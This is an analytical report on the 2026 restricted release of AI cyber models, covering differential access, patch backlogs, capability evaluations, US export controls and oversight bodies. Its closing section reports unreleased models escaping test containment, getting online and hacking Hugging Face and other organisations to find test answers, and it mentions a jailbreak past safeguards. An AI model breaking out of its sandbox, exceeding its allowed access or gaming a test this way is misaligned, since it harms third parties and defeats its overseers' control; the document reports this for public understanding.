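Differential access means giving defenders a capability before everyone else. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued for it in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find vulnerabilities, but defenders can fix them permanently. If defenders get the model first, they can fix the most dangerous vulnerabilities before attackers start looking.

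Suppose attackers will have an equally good model in six months. Defenders have to find a vulnerability, confirm that it is real, report it to whoever maintains the program, write a fix (a patch) and persuade users to install it. Their head start helps if they finish before then, but if they take seven months, attackers have a month to find and exploit the same vulnerability. A better model speeds up the search, but that helps little if the other steps take most of the time.

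A patch can increase the danger to users who haven't installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. Publishing thousands of patches therefore also shows attackers where to look for flaws on computers whose owners are slow to update.

Carlini and colleagues support their case with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software vast amounts of random data to make it crash. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but defenders now use them as a standard tool. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run too, although attackers could benefit first if developers release models carelessly. The comparison is reassuring about the long run, but it only weakly supports restricting access, because some of the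 most successful fuzzers were free for anyone to download.

Differential access also fails if attackers gain access to the restricted model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview through hosted services, so the company could cut off an account, but someone who stole a partner's login could use the model until then. If each partner had a 0.5 percent chance a year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 22 percent with 50 partners and 63 percent with 200. These figures are illustrative, but giving more defenders access does create more ways for attackers to get in.

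Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement about Mythos through human error and a badly configured website, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The model itself did not leak, but the mistake was embarrassing for a company asking the public to trust it with a dangerous tool.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Anthropic did not give the total number they had fixed in its progress report. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which protects websites and delivers their pages, reported finding 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

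Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic itself scanned. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded how many vulnerabilities the company had reported by 22 May and how many it knew maintainers had patched by then. Anthropic updated these totals on 2 November, and the updated figures include findings from its other models.

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
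| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of about 3 patches a day. The number of reported vulnerabilities without a patch almost tripled, even though the share with one doubled.

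In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a vulnerability becomes public, and many had received their reports only recently. Some had probably fixed vulnerabilities without announcing it. Others already had too much work, and a few asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The 90-day period cannot explain the November figures, because by then every report from before 22 May was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, about 60 percent of them would still have had no known patch. Some of those without a known patch may have been mistaken reports or may have been fixed without an announcement. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

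Anthropic also knew about vulnerabilities that maintainers did not. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of its findings by November, but only 1,862 checked reports had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 findings were duplicates of earlier reports. Anthropic says many others are real and that it has not had the capacity to report them. Until it reports them, the company has a list of weaknesses in other people's software that would be very valuable to a thief or a government.

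Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the totals on Anthropic's dashboard about five months into the project with the company's public ledger of individual findings. The dashboard showed 421 patches, but the ledger listed only 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, which may explain part of the difference. Garrity has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. But he used Anthropic's own records, and others can repeat his count.

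He also found that the model had overrated the severity of its findings. Of the vulnerabilities in the ledger rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. The maintainers' ratings are probably more useful, because they know better how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

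The slow repairs do not mean that differential access failed. Mozilla, which had its own code and engineers and the authority to publish a new version of Firefox, repaired hundreds of vulnerabilities. A volunteer with a job and a family cannot do this, however good the model is. Anthropic's business customers used the public Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and they could patch so many mostly because the software was their own. That is over 20 times the number of open-source patches Anthropic knew of on 22 May, which suggests that much of the defensive work did not require a secret model.

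### How much better the model was

The best early evidence from outside Anthropic came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It tests models on "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which they must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

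AISI also built a simulated company network and asked models to take it over, a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. The network had no staff or software actively defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

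GPT-5.5 soon produced similar results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it scored 71.4 percent on expert-level tasks in AISI's first comparison, while Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in April. These results seemed to support people who thought Anthropic had exaggerated.

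But AISI's April test had used an early version of Mythos Preview. A newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no other model had finished, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely. Two equally capable models could fairly easily score 3 and 6 by chance, though the result on the second simulation makes a real difference more likely.

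Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing's partners had the stronger version from the start. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It estimated that this version was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, the best public model, was 2 or 3 months ahead, so the partners had a lead of roughly four months of ordinary progress, although the estimate is imprecise.

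It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. At 21 large organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But these organisations also began spending far more on searching for them, so an older model might have found many of the same ones with the same budget.

The security company Aisle claimed that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised. The claim is a useful warning against treating every discovery as proof of a unique ability. But Anthropic had already found those vulnerabilities, and recognising a known mistake is easier than finding an unknown one in millions of lines of code. A small model might also raise too many false alarms for anyone to check. Anthropic worried most about models building exploits,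 and a model that recognises a vulnerability may be unable to build an exploit for it.

Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test because its developers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems, but only one proved to be a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding problems, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which problems mattered.

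The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and said it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The curl result supports that claim, but Mozilla's experience is evidence against it. The evidence for a large improvement in developing exploits, which he did not discuss in that passage, is much stronger. He also objected that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched vulnerabilities secret, but that reason does not apply to other information, such as how many vulnerabilities its partners had repaired.

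### How long the advantage could last

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, but soon had to suspend it because of a US government order. The release came before the normal 90-day repair deadline, which would have been 6 July for a vulnerability reported on 7 April. Ordinary users caught up in most subjects, but Fable 5's safeguards against dangerous cyber requests meant that approved defenders kept much of their advantage in security work.

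On 2 June, a week before the release, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the robust safeguards needed for general access. Its engineers may have almost finished them by then, but outsiders could not tell whether they did finish that week or the company accepted weaker protection than it had described.

The advantage over attackers depends on when attackers can use an equally capable model without such safeguards. Open-weight models matter because users can remove their safeguards. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on separate cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 on simulated network attacks. Anthropic had released those models 4 and 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, leading open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months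 behind. CAISI, the American testing body, found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

If open-weight developers stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its results cannot be used to predict whether they can repeat such a large jump. If open-weight developers instead followed the earlier trend, they would match it between March and June 2027, because the best closed models would take about 7 months to reach Mythos Preview's level and open-weight models would take another 4 to 7.

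| Who catches up | Likely date | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, with AISI's first network result | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Open-weight developers, if they repeat the jump | August to November 2026 | 4 to 7 months after April |
| The best closed models, on the earlier trend | November 2026 | 7 months after April |
| Many other AI companies | December 2026 to June 2027 | Anthropic's forecast on 2 June of 6 to 12 months |
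| Open-weight developers, on the earlier trend | March to June 2027 | 11 to 14 months after April |

OpenAI's result in May did not give attackers an equivalent of Mythos Preview, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards and the partners' version of Mythos was stronger. The dates for open-weight models matter more, because AISI had little trouble with those models' safeguards in its tests and the models were cheap to run. A long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

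Even the latest of these dates gives defenders little time to clear the backlog. At the rate Anthropic learned of patches between May and November, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 reports with no known patch, even if Anthropic sent no more. The actual time is probably shorter, because some repairs go unannounced and some reports are mistaken, and AI may speed up repairs. But a head start of a few months helps a company that can repair its own software far more than it helps a volunteer.

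### Commercial motives

A shortage of chips could also explain why Anthropic limited access. Its offer of $100 million in free use is some evidence against this, but that figure is based on the prices Anthropic charged ($25 for a million tokens, or pieces of text, that the model reads, and $125 for a million that it writes), and the use would have cost less to provide. The release of Fable 5 is stronger evidence against a shortage, because it suggests that Anthropic could serve a model of this class to the public after nine weeks. A temporary shortage could still have influenced the decision in April.

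Anthropic may also have feared that rivals would copy the model by training on its answers, but this was probably not its main concern. Several of the first partners, including Google and Microsoft, develop their own AI models, so Anthropic was evidently willing to let some competitors use the model, presumably under contract. A company worried mainly about copying would also have had little reason to release Fable 5 so soon, since a rival could learn from its answers about coding and most other subjects.

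Publicity is harder to rule out. Altman criticised "fear-based marketing" around restricted models, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, which credits Ars Technica. Altman runs a competitor that announced its own restricted cyber model a week after Anthropic did. AISI offered a more neutral reading of the evidence. It saw the models' cyber skills as a by-product of general progress in AI, not one company's breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic may have benefited from the attention and still been right about the danger.

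### One company's choice of who to protect

Whatever its motives, Anthropic decided which organisations could search their software first. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the 11 named partners. Other banks' customers had as much reason to want protection, and better security might also give a bank an advantage over its competitors. Anthropic also gave early access to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which it relied on for sales of its models through their cloud services.

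These choices are easy to defend on security grounds. Much of the world's software runs on those three companies' systems, and a vulnerability there could affect far more people than one in a small firm's website. Somebody also had to decide who came first, because giving everyone access would have given it to attackers too. But choosing sensibly does not establish that a private company should have the power to choose, or give the organisations it rejects a way to appeal.

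So far there is evidence that Anthropic controlled access to the model, but not that it used this control to coerce anyone. Anthropic's technical lead was probably only months, and OpenAI offered defenders an alternative within a week. A company that refused to help a critical hospital or power station would also face strong pressure from governments and the press.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large security projects of this kind. In 2022, Shevlane had proposed something similar for access to AI models. When Anthropic introduced its three tiers of access in October, security teams still had to apply to the company itself.

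## June to October 2026: the US government's role in deciding who gets access

Until 2 June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose the early users of their restricted models themselves. That day, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, and President Trump signed an executive order that offered the federal government a role in choosing early users. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had blocked two of Anthropic's models for more than two weeks, and OpenAI had limited the launch of a new model at the government's request.

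### What the June order asked of developers

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The earlier draft called on developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release (SiliconANGLE, 2026, citing Politico). The version Trump signed allows up to 30 days.

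The order's full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up two easily confused schemes. One is a clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government systems, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to keep members from all scanning the same programs, to confirm which flaws are real, and to decide which patches should come first.

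The other scheme is for AI models. The NSA's director uses a classified set of tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, and may work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get access next.

The 30-day government review comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. Anthropic's first partners had Claude Mythos Preview for 63 days before the company released a public model of the same class. With a full government review first, the public would have waited 93 days.

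No developer has to do any of this, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or permit. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* (2026) nevertheless described the companies as "voluntold", meaning that someone more powerful had volunteered them. That slightly overstates the order, which contains no penalty for refusing. But another clause preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

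### Fable 5 and the silent downgrade

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use, but it had more safeguards. When a request seemed to involve dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic also switched requests that looked like distillation (copying the model by training on its answers) to Opus 4.8, but did not notify users. AI researchers accused the company of misleading its users and hampering open-source research, according to the Stimson Center. On 11 June, Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible too.

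Anthropic presumably kept quiet because people copying the model could use a notice to learn that the filter had caught them, then rephrase their questions until the notices stopped. Without one, they may train their own model on inferior answers and not realise it. But an honest researcher can look much like a copier, because both may send thousands of systematic questions.

Suppose Fable 5 would answer 80 percent of the questions on a test correctly and Opus 4.8 would answer 60 percent. If a researcher gives the test to Fable 5 and the filter silently sends a quarter of the questions to Opus 4.8, the researcher records a score of 75 percent (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60). That score fairly measures the service the researcher received, but it understates what Fable 5 can do for people whose requests don't trigger the filter. It also makes the capability gap between the public model and an unfiltered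 one harder to measure.

The researcher would struggle to discover the switch. The same model can answer a question well once and poorly the next time, so a single poor reply is weak evidence. A reliable comparison with Opus 4.8 requires many repeated questions, which might themselves look like distillation.

Even with the notices, users have to trust Anthropic to report every switch, because the absence of a notice doesn't prove that no switch happened. Customers can't check this themselves, though an auditor with access to the company's logs could. Public release did at least let researchers object to the policy, and Anthropic changed it within two days.

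### Eighteen days of export controls

The next day, 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

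A researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that might let attackers use Fable 5 for hacking. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about the jailbreak, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic said it believed this was the reason for the order.

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign national inside the United States gains access to controlled technology. Lutnick's letter therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

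Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell an individual company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Applying these powers to an AI model was new, as was treating access to a model on an American server as an export. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

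Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it also affected models that had been on the market for months. If so, blocking Fable 5 left those models open to the same jailbreak, although a jailbreak matters more in a model that is better at hacking. Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, because it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier. Lutnick offered no evidence that would let anyone check Anthropic's account.

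On 26 June he allowed listed "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 remained blocked, so access was restored first to the version with fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the danger comes from malicious users, because the government knew who the partners were.

The department removed the remaining controls on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that it did so after reviewing the national security concerns. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government had still not told Anthropic why it imposed the controls. Anthropic might have fixed the jailbreak, the review might have found it less serious than officials feared, or the two sides might have struck a bargain, and how safe the public should feel depends on which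 of these happened.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI was under no such order. On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, it announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it would begin with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". It described this as a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process for later models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

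Press accounts gave the government a larger role than OpenAI's announcement did. According to a Verge article quoted in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, *The Information* reported that Altman had told employees the administration would approve customers case by case. The difference matters because a company can share a list of names without asking permission. Several outlets relayed the report, but it rests on one account of a staff meeting.

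On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest frontier models (reproduced in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said future launches would need explicit government approval of the partners. A White House official denied this, saying that testing was voluntary and that decisions on "timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

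The denial fits the June order but not the export controls, because Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve its foreign users and so had no say in the timing. The official could be right in a narrow sense about GPT-5.6, since OpenAI agreed to a request. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had shown, with Anthropic, that it could restrict access without a company's agreement, and a company in that position might reasonably see a request as more than voluntary.

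There is less evidence that officials were choosing customers one by one. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) presents the change as settled, but relies on CNBC's two sources. Nobody had publicly named a company that the White House turned down. OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, and Anthropic was still taking applications itself in October, although CNBC had suggested that Daybreak and Project Glasswing might not last as company-run schemes. Officials may have approved those users privately, but the companies had not handed over the process.

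Some of the confusion came from the clearinghouse, which the White House (2026) launched as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The Treasury hosts it, and it was already working when the administration announced it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. One of CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The order's section on the clearinghouse does not provide for this, so if the source was right, the administration had expanded the scheme well beyond its published purpose.

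Gold Eagle, as published, addresses a real problem. Anthropic's searches had already produced far more reports than volunteer maintainers could handle, and several companies scanning the same software would make this worse. But a shared list of unrepaired flaws would tempt spies, as Anthropic's own backlog might, and the NSA was among the agencies that helped to set up the clearinghouse. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* (2026) noted that the public could not use the system and that how it would work remained unclear. Without published rules, outsiders cannot tell how long the government may know about a flaw before it tells the people who can fix it.

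The order also gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme for reviewing models. By then, companies wanted a more consistent approach, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*. That is understandable, because within one month the government had imposed a licence requirement on one developer and made a private request to another.

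### Whether government control spreads power

There is a good case for not leaving these decisions to companies. If hackers shut down a hospital or a power station, most of the people they hurt will never have dealt with Anthropic or OpenAI. As in the dispute over military use, voters have no control over a company's directors, who have commercial reasons to favour large customers. Officials also see intelligence about foreign hackers that companies do not.

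The government and developers may also choose different organisations to protect. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence, including restricted models where appropriate, whereas Project Glasswing's first named partners were mostly large technology companies. The government can also order its own civilian agencies to repair their systems. A developer can report flaws but cannot require repairs.

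So government control over access could spread power more widely than company control does, depending on how officials decide who gets access and on who can challenge those decisions.

| | Project Glasswing | June order | Export-control letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Anthropic | The NSA sets the threshold, and developers and officials choose partners together | The Commerce Secretary |
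| Criteria | Broad ones, which Anthropic published in June | Classified tests | No reasons in the first letter |
| How to challenge a decision | No formal appeal | No new right to sue | Apply for a licence, or go to court on limited grounds |
| Role of Congress | None | None in writing the order | It passed the underlying law in 2018 |

By these measures the government's process was no more open than Anthropic's, and in some ways less so. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn what the agency knows. But the government could publish other criteria, such as what kinds of organisation qualify as trusted partners, without revealing any test questions.

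Decisions about access are also hard to appeal. Presidents routinely state in executive orders that the orders create no enforceable rights, so this clause did not single out AI companies. But export-control law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from much of the court review that other agencies face. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon in March. A hospital left off a list of partners would find it harder to challenge the decision, because it may never learn that officials considered it.

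Congress could have set rules for these decisions, but it had passed no broad law on AI by October. It can also investigate, and it controls the agencies' budgets. But in June the administration wrote its order, blocked two models and restored them in less than a month, which left little time for a committee to hold a hearing.

Officials therefore have a lot of room for political favouritism, but the evidence that they used it is mixed. Anthropic was already fighting the administration over military use of Claude, and it received a threat of penalties while OpenAI received a request. But Fable 5 was already public when Amazon reported its jailbreak, whereas GPT-5.6 had not yet come out. Relations with Anthropic had also been improving, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*. Two cases are too few to tell whether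 favouritism or different circumstances led officials to treat the companies differently.

A subtler danger is that officials could make approval depend on how a model describes politics. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* argues that a government able to delay a release could use the time to press for answers it likes. It offers no evidence that anyone did this with GPT-5.6. However, outsiders would find it hard to prove that a model had been changed in this way, because they could see only the version released after the delay.

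Officials also took advice from people with a stake in the outcome. Amazon develops models that compete with Anthropic's, but it also sells Claude through its cloud service and stood to lose business when Fable 5 became unavailable. Its warning could have been sincere. Sacks, who reportedly helped persuade Trump to postpone the order, is a technology investor. He still advises Trump on AI, as does Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The government needs advice from people who understand the technology, and many of them work for or invest in the industry, but it could still publish who advised it before each decision.

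The Stimson Center objects to restricting access, whether a company or a government does it. It argues that gated releases and export controls let a few firms and agencies decide who may use the best AI and what kinds of answers everyone else gets. It adds that restriction works only for a short time, citing an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, and that money spent on guarding access would do more good if spent on repairs. Meanwhile, the administration had proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million.

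The budget proposal supports the Stimson Center's complaint about priorities, because CISA is one of the agencies that the order relies on to protect civilian systems. The Center's argument about time is less convincing, because Mozilla's repairs to Firefox showed that even a short delay can be useful. The Center also accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first Mythos model. Its warning against making such restrictions permanent is stronger, since the security benefit shrinks as rivals catch up, but officials and companies keep their power to decide who gets access.

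### Countries that depend on American models

Lutnick aimed the June controls at foreign users, so they affected foreign governments and companies most directly. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 from everyone ten days after extending Project Glasswing abroad. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got it back first, and the general controls on foreign access lasted another four days.

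Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products also had to act quickly. A sales tool or code-review program might send requests to the model automatically, even if no employee ever opened Anthropic's app. Mondaq's lawyers advised companies to find such connections and disable or redirect them. They also warned that a company that passed an employee's request to a controlled model might itself need to check the employee's nationality. Switching to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, kept a service running.

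The Stimson Center predicts that countries may prefer Chinese models if Washington can withdraw American ones overnight. It names no country that switched because of the June controls. Open weights make the prediction more plausible, because no government can withdraw a model that foreign users have already downloaded. Those users would still need enough chips to run it, and they would have to wait for someone to publish a better version.

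On 17 July, 38 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. According to CNBC, it largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat leading American models on at least one independent test. Sacks called the result "concerning" and blamed American restrictions for slowing the country down. But the controls lasted 18 days and can explain very little of the result, because Moonshot must have been developing Kimi K3 for much longer. The controls better explain why a foreign customer might choose Kimi K3.

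*AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described both the US and Chinese governments as increasing their control over frontier models and wanting a say in when developers release them and who may use them. Beijing did not stop Moonshot from presenting Kimi K3 four days after that article appeared. Still, a country that moves from American to Chinese models may exchange one government's influence for another's, unless it can download the weights.

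### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". A September order had adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and he has no background in technology. He sees AI as a national security issue and had already argued against pausing its development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

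The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It will exist for 120 days, until 12 February 2027, and by then it must report to Trump on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Trump's science advisers will contribute a separate study of risk, led by Sacks.

Three vice chairs run the AI task force's committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, handles critical infrastructure. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), handles law enforcement. The third is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memo calling the company a supply-chain risk. His committee will design a system for developers to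 warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

Early warnings could prevent harm, especially when a flaw affects several companies' models. But Anthropic lost the use of Fable 5 after officials heard about a jailbreak, so developers may hesitate to report jailbreaks of their own models. The force's leaders seem to expect some reluctance, since they said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies would probably report more freely if they knew in advance which problems would lead to a suspension and how to get it lifted.

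The force has no announced power to punish a company that stays silent. Its first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, and Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Its charter proposes considering whether the law should require developers to report security breaches and jailbreaks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Congress would have to pass such a law, and several influential Republican senators did not know about the force before Trump announced it, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that a task force was no substitute for legislation.

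The administration also has not publicly given the force the job of approving a model's users. The powers that mattered in June remain with the Commerce Department, which is responsible for licences, and the NSA, which is responsible for the threshold for covered models. But the force's leaders have considerable influence through their main jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Ferguson's commission can investigate companies.

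The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. It will coordinate prosecutions and civil cases and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force met six companies that had signed the voluntary White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The force's 120 days end less than two weeks after the January deadline, so unless Trump extends them, the force will have little time to see whether the companies complied.

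## July to December 2026: incidents and discoveries involving unreleased models

In the first seven months of 2026, AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing or using internally broke into other organisations' computers. The public first heard of this on 16 July, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) had broken into its systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

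OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The test was meant to keep them off the internet, but they found flaws in OpenAI's software, got online and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model for internal use did most of the hacking. OpenAI (2026) had already said that it never intended to release that model, so a safety rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

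### How long the news took

Other cases came out over the next two months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told those affected | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first | Was the model unreleased? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 11 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July, after Hugging Face had found the attack itself | 16 July | Hugging Face | Mostly an internal research model, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol |
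| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister | An internal model |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July | Anthropic | One was an internal research model, and the others were Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 |
| A fourth case (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic | An early version of Opus 4.6 |
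| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal | Google would not name the version |

Much of the delay in disclosure came before the developers knew about the incidents. Three days after finding its first three cases, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, and it told the public three days later. By then the earliest case was about three months old. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open internet access to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that helped to run the tests. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, so for much of the time they treated real companies as part of the exercise.

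Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. But it overlooked one set of runs and missed the January case until August, according to Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Outsiders could hardly have found the case sooner, since Anthropic had missed it in its own records.

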